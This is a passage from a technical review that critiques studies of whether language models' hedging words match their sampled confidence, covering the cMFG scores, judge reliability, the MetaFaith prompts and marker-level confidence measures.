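Ties in confidence cause another difficulty. With 20 samples, confidence can take only a few dozen values, and on easy questions many answers will have a confidence of exactly 1.0. Suppose this is true of 950 out of 1,000 answers, and the other 50 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Nine of the ten groups then have no width, so the whole score comes from the lowest 100 answers, half of which also have a confidence of 1.0. A model that never hedged would score 0.75, even though its confidence covers the full scale.

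The choice of score affects both the models' results and their ranking. With a prompt that asked for hedges, GPT-5 scored 0.51 on cMFG and 0.61 on cMFG*, averaged over ten sets of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.54 and 0.70. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked behind Gemini 3 Flash on cMFG but ahead of it on cMFG*. Empty bins may have lowered these models' cMFG scores, or a narrow range may have raised their cMFG* scores, and we can't tell which from the averages.

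Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to hedge more faithfully, and those models score between 0.81 and 0.84 on both cMFG and cMFG*. The old score, cMFG, is more convincing because it fills in empty bins at 0.5, so wording that ignores confidence can't get much above 0.75. On cMFG*, such wording could reach 0.84 if the model's confidence covered less than two-thirds of the scale.

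### How well judge models read hedges

Both scores depend on a judge model to turn wording into a number. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested the judges by adding hedges to 300 PopQA answers and comparing the judges' scores with the average values survey respondents had given the same hedges. The 2024 setup's correlation with the survey was 0.21 for the scores and 0.06 for their rankings, so its ordering of the hedges barely matched the survey's. The *MetaFaith* setup, Gemini 2.0 Flash with a new prompt, reached 0.665 and 0.643 on the same measures. It did about as well on 800 longer texts that people had rated for Ghafouri and colleagues.

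The 0.665 probably somewhat overstates how well the judge agrees with people. The team tried seven judge models with several prompts and kept the combination that agreed best with people. The chosen prompt also contains scored examples, including "probably" at 0.689 and "about even" at 0.506. Both phrases are in the survey, so the prompt gave the judge some of the answers it was tested on.

If the judge is poor and its errors are random, even a model that hedged exactly the right answers would show only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence. This weakens the 2024 finding that, when the prompt asked for hedges, they were only loosely related to confidence. It does not affect the finding about the plain prompt, because those answers contained no hedges to misread.

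The faithfulness score depends on how high the decisiveness ratings are as well as their order, but a correlation doesn't test whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how far judges' ratings were from those of human readers. They had four language models write hedged answers at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to rate 10,000 of the answers from 0 to 100. The table takes the square roots of their mean squared errors to give typical errors on that scale.

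| Method of scoring a hedge | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| 2024 prompt with GPT-5 mini | 20 |
| 2024 prompt with GPT-5 | 17 |
| Simpler prompt with GPT-5 | 14 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7 |

An error of 17 points is 0.17 on the decisiveness scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.13, so even a model with perfect hedges would score only about 0.87. The small trained model is far more accurate, but it had an advantage because its training data came from the same pool of workers and covered the same kinds of hedge.

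The human ratings are also less settled than the table suggests. Tao and colleagues worked out the usual ratings for each level from the workers who followed the instructions most reliably, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average. This left about 12,800 of the 50,000 ratings. Only 1,622 expressions kept the required three ratings, and 988 of those were at the "moderate" level. Some of the discarded ratings were clearly mistakes, such as 100 for a refusal to answer. But removing three-quarters of the ratings must also have removed some real disagreement about what a phrase like "probably" means, so individual readers' ratings could differ from the judge's by much more than 17 points.

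The same study tested whether hedges track correctness. GPT-5 mini worded a right PopQA answer more confidently than a wrong one about 57% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 67% of the time with a prompt that asked for hedging. The percentages it stated were higher for the right answer 79% of the time, and a measure based on repeated answers favored the right answer 81% of the time. The repeated answers therefore contained information about the model's mistakes that its hedges left out. On SimpleQA, a harder set of questions, hedges from the prompt that asked for hedging did better than the measure based on repeated answers, 81% against 73%. The test counted a refusal as zero confidence, which may have helped the hedges on questions that the model often gets wrong.

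People and models may also attach different levels of confidence to the same hedge. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychology studies going back to 1967 into a list of 115 expressions, each with a value from an average of 336 human ratings. "Impossible" has a value of 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 the list with five worked examples, then used the human values to predict which of the models' answers were correct. This worked better than chance in seven of eight tests. For GPT-4o, it beat semantic entropy by 5.6 percentage points on a set of science questions but did worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems.

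Duan and colleagues then used the correctness of each model's answers to learn a new value for every expression, and found large differences from the human values. For example, models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to it. The learned values reflect how often answers containing a hedge were right, so easier questions would raise them. They therefore don't show what a model means by its words or whether its answers varied. Because the faithfulness score defines decisiveness by how sure the wording sounds to a person, the result is more a warning for readers than a fault in the score.

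### Whether repeated answers measure uncertainty

Measured intrinsic confidence also depends on how researchers obtain the extra answers. *MetaFaith* used beam search with a beam size of 20. In its usual form, beam search keeps the most probable partial answers at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and divides the rest among 19 other cities. In 20 random draws, "Paris" would come up about 19 times, for a confidence of 0.95. A beam search that returned each city once would give 0.05, and one that returned 20 phrasings of "It's Paris" would give 1.0. Neither beam search result is the share of resampled answers that agree. The 2026 paper uses ordinary sampling, so its scores and those in *MetaFaith* may not measure quite the same thing.

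The two papers also treat refusals differently from the 2024 study, which counted them as contradicting nothing. The newer method counts a sample that the judge labels "not applicable" as half a contradiction, so eight refusals in 20 samples would lower the confidence to 0.8. Counting refusals this way seems more reasonable, although the prompt asks the judge only for "Yes" or "No".

The number of samples limits the score's precision. At a true agreement rate of 0.6, the standard error is 0.15 with 10 samples, 0.11 with 20, and 0.05 with 100. With 20 samples, this noise alone would limit a model to a score of about 0.93, even if its hedges matched its confidence perfectly and its confidence levels were evenly spread. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found little benefit beyond 20 samples. That may be true for averages over many questions, but a single answer's score could easily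 be off by 0.1.

Temperature changes how much the sampled answers vary, so it also changes the faithfulness score, even when the wording stays the same. A model may need different hedges if a product runs it at a different temperature than the test did.

Other measures of confidence give very different scores. In a side experiment for *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested several alternatives to repeated answers on PopQA. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had a cMFG of 0.59 using repeated answers, 0.37 using a percentage stated by the model and 0.21 using the probability of the full answer text. They kept repeated answers partly because the alternatives agreed poorly with decisiveness. That reason is awkward because the score is supposed to test this agreement.

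A better reason is that agreement among repeated answers predicts mistakes. In a comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, which used ten samples at a temperature of 0.8, agreement predicted correctness with a mean squared error of 0.147, compared with 0.152 for the signal from the models' internal activations and 0.171 for stated confidence.

Stated confidence also depended heavily on the form of the question. The team asked the models for a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers lost points. No two of these measures had a correlation above 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 27% of those cases. All the models came from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

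Agreement between samples doesn't reveal a misconception that a model repeats every time, and if the model states it without hedging, the answer gets a perfect faithfulness score. The samples also all use the same wording of the question, so a model whose samples all agree may still give a different answer under another prompt, as the changed answers in the 2024 study suggest.

Even hedges that closely match the samples don't show that a model can detect its own uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations before it began answering, to predict whether its samples would disagree. In 11 tests on factual questions, the probes at their best layer ranked a question with more disagreement above one with less about 88% of the time. A program that saw only the words of the question did so about 81% of the time. A model could therefore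 learn to hedge on certain kinds of questions, such as who wrote the screenplay of an obscure film, and its hedges would match its samples fairly well even if it hadn't detected its own uncertainty.

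## Sixteen models and a prompt about self-knowledge

The 2024 study tested five commercial models on short factual questions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues widened the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. They then tried to raise the scores with new prompts that tell the model it has a keen sense of its own uncertainty. Average scores rose for all 14 models given these prompts. It is much less clear whether the models shifted their hedges to the answers that needed them, because a model can score 0.75 by wording every answer as a toss-up, and almost none of the new scores are higher.

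### The models, the questions and the scoring

Two of the sixteen models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini, are commercial. The other 14 are open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo2 and Tülu 3 families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the open models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set. PopQA and SimpleQA contain trivia, and SelfAware mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones. Other sets cover competition mathematics, school science and academic subjects. Several are multiple-choice and ask only for a letter or a number, so a hedged answer might be "probably B".

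The team used five prompts. The plain one contained only the question and brief instructions for the task. The other four each added a sentence:

- The basic prompt asked the model to hedge precisely if it was uncertain, as in the 2024 study.
- The "genuine" prompt asked for hedges faithful to the model's "GENUINE internal confidence or uncertainty".
- The "human" prompt asked the model to convey its confidence "as a human would".
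- The "perception" prompt told it to rely only on its own perception.

The team estimated intrinsic confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same prompt and having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether those answers supported each assertion. In one answer to the basic prompt, printed in the appendix, GPT-4o-Mini named A.R. Rahman as the producer of the film *Yuva* without a hedge. Several of the other answers named Mani Ratnam, who did produce it. Confidence in the Rahman answer was only 0.40, so it scored 0.40. For the screenwriter of *Partner*, the model wrote "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", which was also wrong but scored 0.85 because its decisiveness of 0.25 was close to its confidence of 0.10.

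A third example shows a flaw in the scoring. Asked who wrote *The New Troy*, the model replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. The other answers were much the same, so the reply got a confidence of 1.0. Its decisiveness was 0.35, so it scored only 0.35. Liu and colleagues present it as an example of poor alignment, but a model that never names an author and expresses uncertainty each time seems to be hedging properly. The score is low because the judge treated "the author is uncertain" as a claim that all the samples supported, and under this scoring a well-supported claim should sound firm.

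### One-sentence requests to hedge

With the plain prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedges, and average decisiveness was close to 1.0 even when confidence was low. Using the best of the five prompts for each set of questions raised the range to 0.50 to 0.62. This slightly overstates the prompts' benefit, because the highest of five scores is partly due to luck.

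Liu and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of the request is unimportant. That holds on average across the 16 models, with each of the four requests scoring between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.45 for the plain prompt. But the wording can matter a lot for a particular model and task. Gemini scored 0.60 on PopQA with the basic prompt and 0.72 with the "genuine" one. OLMo2-7B scored 0.13 on a set of science questions with the basic prompt and 0.64 with the "human" one, although a score as low as 0.13 may come from a scoring fault, as with the zeros on HaluEval.

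Larger models did only slightly better, if at all. With the best prompts, the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.59, 0.61 and 0.62 from smallest to largest, while Tülu 3 scored 0.55 with 8 billion parameters and 0.50 with 70 billion. The team also fitted a regression to all 800 scores. The model, its size, training and accuracy, the prompt and the set of questions together explained 36.5% of the variation. Size had a slight effect, and models that were more accurate than others on the same questions had slightly lower scores.

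The paper also says that commercial models tend to do better than open ones. Gemini did well, but GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.52 with the best prompts, among the lowest scores in the study. Leaving out HaluEval raises its score to 0.57, still below the average for most open models. Two commercial models with such different results can't support a general claim.

### Did later training help?

Tülu 3 is unusually useful for testing how training affects hedging because its developers released versions from each stage. They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 and trained it first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems.

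According to *MetaFaith*, cMFG rose from each of the three stages to the next, which suggests that reinforcement learning may help models follow a request to hedge. The table gives the paper's own averages for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 base | Tülu 3, first stage | Tülu 3, second stage | Tülu 3, third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Basic | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
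| Genuine | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Human | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Perception | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Best for each set | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The steady rise appears with the "perception" prompt and in the bottom row, which takes the best prompt for each set. With the basic prompt, the final model did worse than both earlier versions, and with the "genuine" prompt all three were equal. The largest total rise is 0.03, whereas changing the prompt can move a single score by more than 0.1, so the table is little evidence that the third stage helped.

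The paper also claims that base models hedge less faithfully than their instruction-tuned versions. Its figures support this for Qwen2.5-7B and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose own instruction-tuned version averaged 0.52 with the plain prompt and 0.60 with the best ones. But the finished version of Tülu 3, another instruction-tuned model built on the same Llama base, scored lower than the base model with four of the five prompts. The effect seems to depend on how a developer does the later training, but the study can't show which part of that training makes the difference.

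The correlations between average decisiveness and average confidence show a different pattern from cMFG. The Llama base model had the strongest correlation of the 16, at 0.65, followed by Tülu 3 after its first stage of training, at 0.40. The correlation was 0.14 for the finished Tülu model and −0.09 for Llama's own instruction-tuned version. Correlations between averages are weak evidence about individual answers, but these give no sign that later training made wording follow confidence more closely.

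### Twelve richer prompts

The team next tested five of the models on PopQA, SelfAware and SimpleQA, using 12 strategies that each added something to the basic request to hedge. Some were ordinary techniques, such as giving worked examples, giving step-by-step instructions, or having the model review and revise its answer. Others borrowed from human psychology. One prompt gave the model a shy personality, and another told it that it had recently made an overconfident decision and now felt more cautious. A third asked it to imagine being a light bulb that shines steadily when it is sure and flickers when it isn't.

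The best strategies raised a model's average by up to 0.08, from a starting point between 0.56 and 0.60. Some strategies lowered it. The shy personality lowered the scores of Gemini and GPT-4o-Mini to about 0.55, perhaps because it encouraged caution whether or not the model was sure. Having Qwen2.5-7B revise its own answers lowered its average from 0.58 to 0.53.

Worked examples that included reasoning about uncertainty were the most reliable. The team made four for each prompt, much as Yona and colleagues had, but added a description of thinking through the uncertainty.

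Liu and colleagues conclude that no strategy worked in every setting, but this one raised 14 of the 15 scores (five models on three sets of questions) and lowered the other by only 0.01. The same examples without the reasoning did less well and lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.55.

Yona and colleagues had suggested that prompts with many more examples might work better than four. Liu and colleagues found only small gains in early experiments with 10, 15 and 20 examples, and four examples with reasoning did about as well as 20. This makes it less likely that the models in the 2024 study did badly just because they saw too few examples.

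The gains from all 12 strategies may be slightly overstated, because the team tried five to ten wordings of most of them and kept the wording of each that had the best average on these same models and questions. Even so, the highest average for any model was 0.66, below the 0.71 a model would get by wording every answer at a decisiveness of 0.7.

### How MetaFaith writes its prompts

Psychologists use the term metacognition for awareness of one's own thinking. A person with high metacognitive sensitivity tends to be more confident when right than when wrong. MetaFaith rests on the hypothesis that models will hedge more faithfully if a prompt encourages this kind of self-awareness. The method works in four steps:

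1. A fixed "master prompt" asks a second language model, the generator, to write ten system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question). They should help any model match its wording to its true uncertainty.
2. The master prompt includes a description of one strategy for the generator to follow.
3. The developer gives one of the resulting prompts to the model that will answer the questions.
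4. That model gets each question together with the basic request to hedge, and answers as usual.

The method needs no training or access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. The team had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each write ten prompts for every strategy, then averaged the results so that they wouldn't depend on the wording of a single prompt. In early tests, prompts that people wrote on the same principles worked about as well.

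The team used three prompting strategies. "Reflect" has the model think about its confidence before answering. "Sensitivity" tells the model that it can accurately detect its own uncertainty, even on hard questions, and should make that uncertainty an integral part of its answer. The third, which the team used for its main results, combines the sensitivity claim with a list of 17 hedges and their numerical values, taken from a survey of how people interpret such phrases. For example, "almost certain" is 0.92, "probably" is 0.69, "about even" is 0.51 and "almost no chance" is 0.07.

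The list is an odd tool for answering questions. Nine of its phrases have values above 0.5 and the other eight have values below 0.25, so none suits a model with a confidence of 0.4. The eight low phrases are also awkward to use about one's own answer. Someone with little faith in a guess would normally say "I'm not sure, but maybe Harold Pinter" rather than "It's improbable that Harold Pinter wrote it". The prompts do allow similar phrases that aren't on the list.

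The instructions also don't quite match the test. A sample prompt in the paper asks for wording that reflects the model's confidence "in the correctness of your answer", and the psychological idea of sensitivity also concerns correctness. The faithfulness score instead measures agreement with the model's other answers, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would lose points for hedging a wrong answer it gives every time.

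### Higher scores, and where the 61% comes from

The team tested the combined strategy on the 14 instruction-tuned models and all ten sets of questions. The models averaged between 0.63 and 0.69, up from between 0.39 and 0.60 with the basic prompt. Each model's average was also 0.03 to 0.14 higher than with the best simple prompt for each set. In a 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues used MetaFaith prompts as a baseline and got cMFG scores of 0.64 and 0.51 in two comparisons, so the method does not always reach 0.63.

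The prompts did not greatly change how often the models were right. Compared with the basic prompt, average accuracy fell by 0.03 or 0.04 for four models and stayed the same or rose for the other ten. Accuracy rose most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.35 to 0.43.

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 61%, which matches the larger Tülu 3 model's rise in average score from 0.39 to 0.63. With the basic prompt, that model scored 0.14 and 0.13 on two multiple-choice sets. Both scores are below the cMFG floor of about 0.25, so they probably reflect how the scoring handled empty bins or one-letter answers. Without those two sets, the model's average rises from about 0.46 to 0.64, or roughly 40%.

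Gemini's result depends even more on a doubtful score. Its average rose from 0.61 with the best simple prompts to 0.65 with MetaFaith, but that includes a jump from 0.00 to 0.68 on HaluEval. On the other nine datasets, MetaFaith's elaborate prompts averaged 0.65, no better than the 0.66 from the single sentence asking Gemini to convey its confidence as a human would.

GPT-4o-Mini still improves when HaluEval is left out, averaging 0.57 with the best simple prompts and 0.64 with MetaFaith. On the three datasets used to test the 12 richer strategies, all five models also scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher with MetaFaith than with the worked examples that included reasoning. This comparison is a fairer measure of what the method adds than the 61% figure.

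### Is it the self-knowledge or the list of hedges?

To test whether the claim about self-knowledge mattered, the team removed it from the combined strategy, kept the list of hedges, and compared the two versions on PopQA with four models. They had also tested the "sensitivity" strategy, which makes the claim without the list, so the results cover the claim alone, the list alone, and both together. The table uses the prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

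| Model | Basic prompt | List only | Self-knowledge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The list alone raises GPT-4o-Mini from 0.57 to 0.69, about two thirds of its total gain of 0.18. For the other models, the list alone accounts for between about half (Gemini) and more than four-fifths (Llama) of the gain. Liu and colleagues call the self-knowledge framing "a crucial component", which seems too strong when most of the improvement occurs without it.

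But the list isn't crucial either. With the claim about self-knowledge and no list, GPT-4o-Mini still gets five-sixths of the gain, and Llama gets all of it. The effects of these two parts of the prompt overlap so much that the share of the gain we attribute to each depends on which we add first. One explanation is that both make the model hedge more often, and that either alone is enough to produce most of the gain.

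Adding the self-knowledge claim to the list raised the score by 0.03 to 0.07 in all eight comparisons (four models and two generators), so a small real effect is plausible. However, the paper reports two sets of PopQA results for the full strategy, and they differ by a similar amount. GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.75 in this experiment and 0.72 in the main results. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.72 or 0.74 in this experiment, depending on the generator, and 0.68 in the main results. The paper describes the set-up as the same and doesn't explain the difference.

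The experiment also lacks a prompt that presses the model just as hard to express uncertainty but makes no claim about self-knowledge. The "sensitivity" prompts do both, so either could be responsible for their effect. Two of the 12 earlier strategies suggest that the claim is not enough by itself. One began "You possess a perfect internal model of epistemic certainty", and the other credited the model with strong metacognitive awareness. On PopQA, Gemini, GPT-4o-Mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.62 and 0.66 with these two strategies, no higher than each model scored with the list alone.

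### Better tracking or milder wording?

A higher cMFG could mean that a model now hedges the answers its samples contradict, or that it hedges everything more. If confidence is spread evenly over the scale, adding "very good chance" to every answer would give a score of about 0.65, and adding "probably" would give about 0.71. With MetaFaith, the 14 models' averages range from 0.63 to 0.69, close to those scores.

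Only two of the 140 combinations of model and question set scored above 0.75, the highest score that wording unrelated to confidence can reach under the same assumption. Both were from Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.77 and 0.79 on two multiple-choice sets. These two results are the most likely to reflect hedges that follow confidence, though the doubts about how the scoring handled one-letter answers apply to them too. GPT-4o-Mini's 0.75 on PopQA is one of the strongest results in the paper, but the model would get the same score by describing every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong.

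The scores were also similar across models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 70 billion both averaged 0.63, although their accuracy was 0.28 and 0.50 respectively. We'd expect this if the prompts gave all the models a similar moderate tone, and it would be a little surprising if the prompts had brought out self-knowledge that varied from model to model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can hedge the answers it should hedge and still express the wrong level of confidence.

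A correlation between decisiveness and confidence across individual answers would help decide between the two explanations. The team must have had both numbers for every answer, since cMFG depends on them, but the paper and its appendices give this correlation only for the five simple prompts, not for MetaFaith prompts. They compare average decisiveness only for the plain and basic prompts. The basic prompt made models sound less sure, but still surer than their samples justified. Without the same figures for MetaFaith, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from decisiveness tracking confidence more closely.

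The scores could also have risen because the sampled answers changed. Each new prompt applies to both the answer being scored and the 20 extra answers, so it can change the measured confidence as well as the wording. For example, if a prompt led the model to name a different person on each run, the measured confidence would fall and more closely match a hedge that was already there.

Several of the scored examples in the judge's instructions come from the same survey as the list of hedges. The tested models were therefore choosing from a list that included phrases the judge had been given values for, whereas under the basic prompt they made up their own hedges. This is reasonable because the values are based on people's answers, but some of the improvement may come from hedges that are easier for this judge to score.

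One of those examples also has the wrong score. It begins "There's little chance that anyone other than", then names José María Arguedas as the director of *Mata*. The sentence means that Arguedas was almost certainly the director, yet its score is 0.129, the survey's value for "little chance". Someone seems to have inserted the hedge into a sentence that reversed its meaning. "Little chance" was on the list given to the models, so the judge may have scored some of their most confident answers as very doubtful.

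### What the human judges compared

Liu and colleagues also report that three graduate students who work with language models preferred the MetaFaith answers 83% of the time. The students compared 120 pairs, one for each of three models on ten questions from each of four sets. Each pair contained three answers that a model gave with the basic prompt and three that it gave with a MetaFaith prompt. The students chose the side that conveyed the model's uncertainty in a more helpful, informative and reliable way, or declared a tie. The order was random, and ties did not count as wins.

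The students agreed closely, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They were told to ignore whether the answers were correct but could consider whether the three answers conflicted. They could therefore sometimes see that a model was inconsistent and check whether its wording reflected that, which makes their judgments more relevant than a vote on style alone.

But three answers give only a rough idea of consistency. If a model's answers split 12 to 8 between two names, three independent answers will all give the same name about 28% of the time, and the judge would see no conflict. The paper doesn't report whether the students' choices matched the faithfulness scores of the answers they saw.

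The MetaFaith answers were also easy to spot, because phrases such as "very good chance" would have stood out beside plainer answers and the students knew the purpose of the study. The students compared MetaFaith only with the basic prompt, so the result doesn't show that people prefer it to the worked examples, to the bare list of hedges, or to a model that adds "probably" to everything.

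## Whether models use hedges consistently in their own way

The tests so far all score hedges by what people usually take them to mean. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" only when about 90% of its samples agree with the answer. Most readers would take "perhaps" to mean something much weaker, so the answer would get a low faithfulness score. But a user who had learned this habit could interpret the word correctly, and software could replace every "perhaps" with "very probably". The low score would reflect the model's unusual use of the word, but the hedge would still carry information about how much its answers vary.

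Liu, Zong and colleagues raised this objection to the 2024 study in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025). Using seven models and seven sets of questions, they gave each hedge a value equal to the share of answers containing it that were correct. The calibration error averaged 8 percentage points when they applied these values to new questions from the same set, and 18 when they applied them to questions from a different set. But accuracy doesn't measure intrinsic confidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Liu and Cohan therefore ran a similar test that compared hedges with the model's own sampled answers instead of the facts.

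### What a hedge is worth to the model

They define a hedge's marker internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge. If *S* sentences contain the hedge and their confidences are *c*₁ to *c*ₛ, then:

marker internal confidence = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₛ) ÷ S

If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its value is their average, 0.70. Every hedge gets a separate value for each model and each task. Nobody has to judge how sure "I think" sounds, so the calculation avoids the unreliable decisiveness ratings that cMFG relies on.

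Liu and Cohan tested 13 commercial and open models on 11 sets of questions. They prompted the models for short, precisely hedged answers with at most one hedge per sentence. A second model picked out the hedges and merged close variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker. They discarded sentences with more than one hedge, along with hedges that a model used fewer than ten times.

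Four of their seven metrics carry the argument:

- Error within a task shows how well a hedge's value predicts the confidence of new sentences from the same task. If "I think" has a value of 0.70 and two new sentences have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 0.15.
- Error across tasks is the same calculation with values taken from a different task.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' values within a task, divided by their mean. It is zero if every hedge has the same value.
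- Ranking agreement is the Spearman correlation between the orders in which two tasks place the hedges.

The other three measure how much each hedge's value varies between tasks, and whether the values rise with accuracy or with cMFG.

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread | Ranking agreement | Same, without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
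| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

### The same hedge on easy and hard questions

The error was higher across tasks than within them for all 13 models, rising on average from 0.12 to 0.20. GPT-5 had one of the largest increases, from 0.11 to 0.26, while Qwen3-32B's error barely changed. GPT-5 had the same error across tasks as GPT-5 Nano and a higher one than GPT-5 Mini, although Liu and Cohan write that larger models in each family consistently did better.

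A small error within a task doesn't prove that the hedges carry information. If nearly all of a model's answers to a set of easy questions have a confidence around 0.95, any word in those answers would predict their confidence well. The paper doesn't report the error from guessing the task's average confidence for every answer, which would be a useful comparison. On the other hand, sampling noise alone would produce an average error of about 0.08 for answers with a true agreement rate of 0.66.

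A table in the paper gives the values of six randomly chosen hedges for Qwen3-32B on five of the 11 tasks. The five are PopQA and SimpleQA (hard trivia), WNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), MMLU (academic subjects), and SciQ (science exam questions).

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | WNLI | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
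| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence is higher when a science answer contains "possibly" (0.86) than when an answer about an obscure film contains "probably" (0.66). Assigning each hedge a single confidence level for both subjects would therefore mislead users.

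People's hedges also depend on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a more common event. For Qwen3-32B, the value of "probably" rose with the ease of the task. If the model had a fixed private scale on which "probably" meant a confidence of about 0.66, it would use the word less often on easy questions, and the value would stay near 0.66. For seven of the 13 models, the correlation between hedges' values and accuracy across tasks was above 0.6. This is good evidence that the models weren't using a fixed scale.

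The prompt may have caused much of the problem, however. It included the instruction "provide only your hedged answer", which applied whether or not the model was unsure. Qwen3-32B wrote, "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", although its confidence in that answer was 1.0. A model that has to hedge even when it is sure will attach "likely" to near-certainties, which are more common in easy tasks. In a survey that the paper uses, the median probability people assigned to "probably" was 0.70, which is close to Qwen3-32B's value on PopQA and far below its value on SciQ. The models still left some sentences unhedged. A prompt that called for hedges only when the model was unsure, like the basic prompt in *MetaFaith*, would have tested the objection more fairly.

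Another experiment suggests that models choose words inconsistently even when they don't have to judge their own uncertainty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 sampled probabilities for an event, such as a flood or a drug reaction, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase each time for the same prompt. Across prompts, though, they often described a lower probability with a phrase that means a higher one, and their choices also depended on the subject of the prediction. Giving the models the most likely probability directly reduced the subject's effect but didn't fix these reversals. The calibration score was also lower for models that used fewer phrases, so reversals alone don't explain a low score.

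### How far apart the hedges are

Within a task, the models' hedges had similar values. The spread ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models, and Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to distinguish hedges by confidence. The paper's text gives the lower end of the range as 0.17, but its table lists two Gemini models at 0.08.

A low spread is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The low end of the scale is rarely useful for describing a model's own best answer, although models do sometimes use weaker phrases, such as GPT-5's "not completely sure". In the same survey of human readers, the eight hedges from "about even" to "almost certain" have median values between 0.50 and 0.95, with a spread of 0.19. A model that used those eight exactly as people do would therefore fall in the middle of the range that the paper treats as too narrow.

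A few unstable answers among thousands are enough to make a model's confidence range from 0 to 1 within a task. Liu and Cohan found that confidence generally spanned this range in each task, but that doesn't show, as they argue, that the models had plenty of uncertainty to express. If nearly every answer in a task is stable, most hedges will have high values however well the model uses them.

A better test compares the gap between two hedges with the variation within each. On PopQA, Qwen3-32B's "probably" has a value of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and its "possibly" has a value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.16. If both follow bell curves, a randomly chosen "probably" answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen "possibly" answer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the two hedges didn't differ in confidence. The same calculation gives 60% on SelfAware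 and 93% on HaluEval. The model's choice between these two hedges is therefore related to its confidence, but on PopQA they have the highest and lowest values of the six hedges, so other pairs would be harder to tell apart.

The scoring may also have made the values more similar. To estimate confidence, the judge model compares each extra answer with the whole sentence, including its hedge. An answer that names Alex van Warmerdam doesn't strictly contradict "It was possibly Harold Pinter." If the judge sometimes found no contradiction in such cases, it would have overestimated confidence for answers with hedges like "possibly". The judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of 300 checked examples, but the annotators followed the same instruction and could have done the same.

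### Rankings without the unhedged sentences

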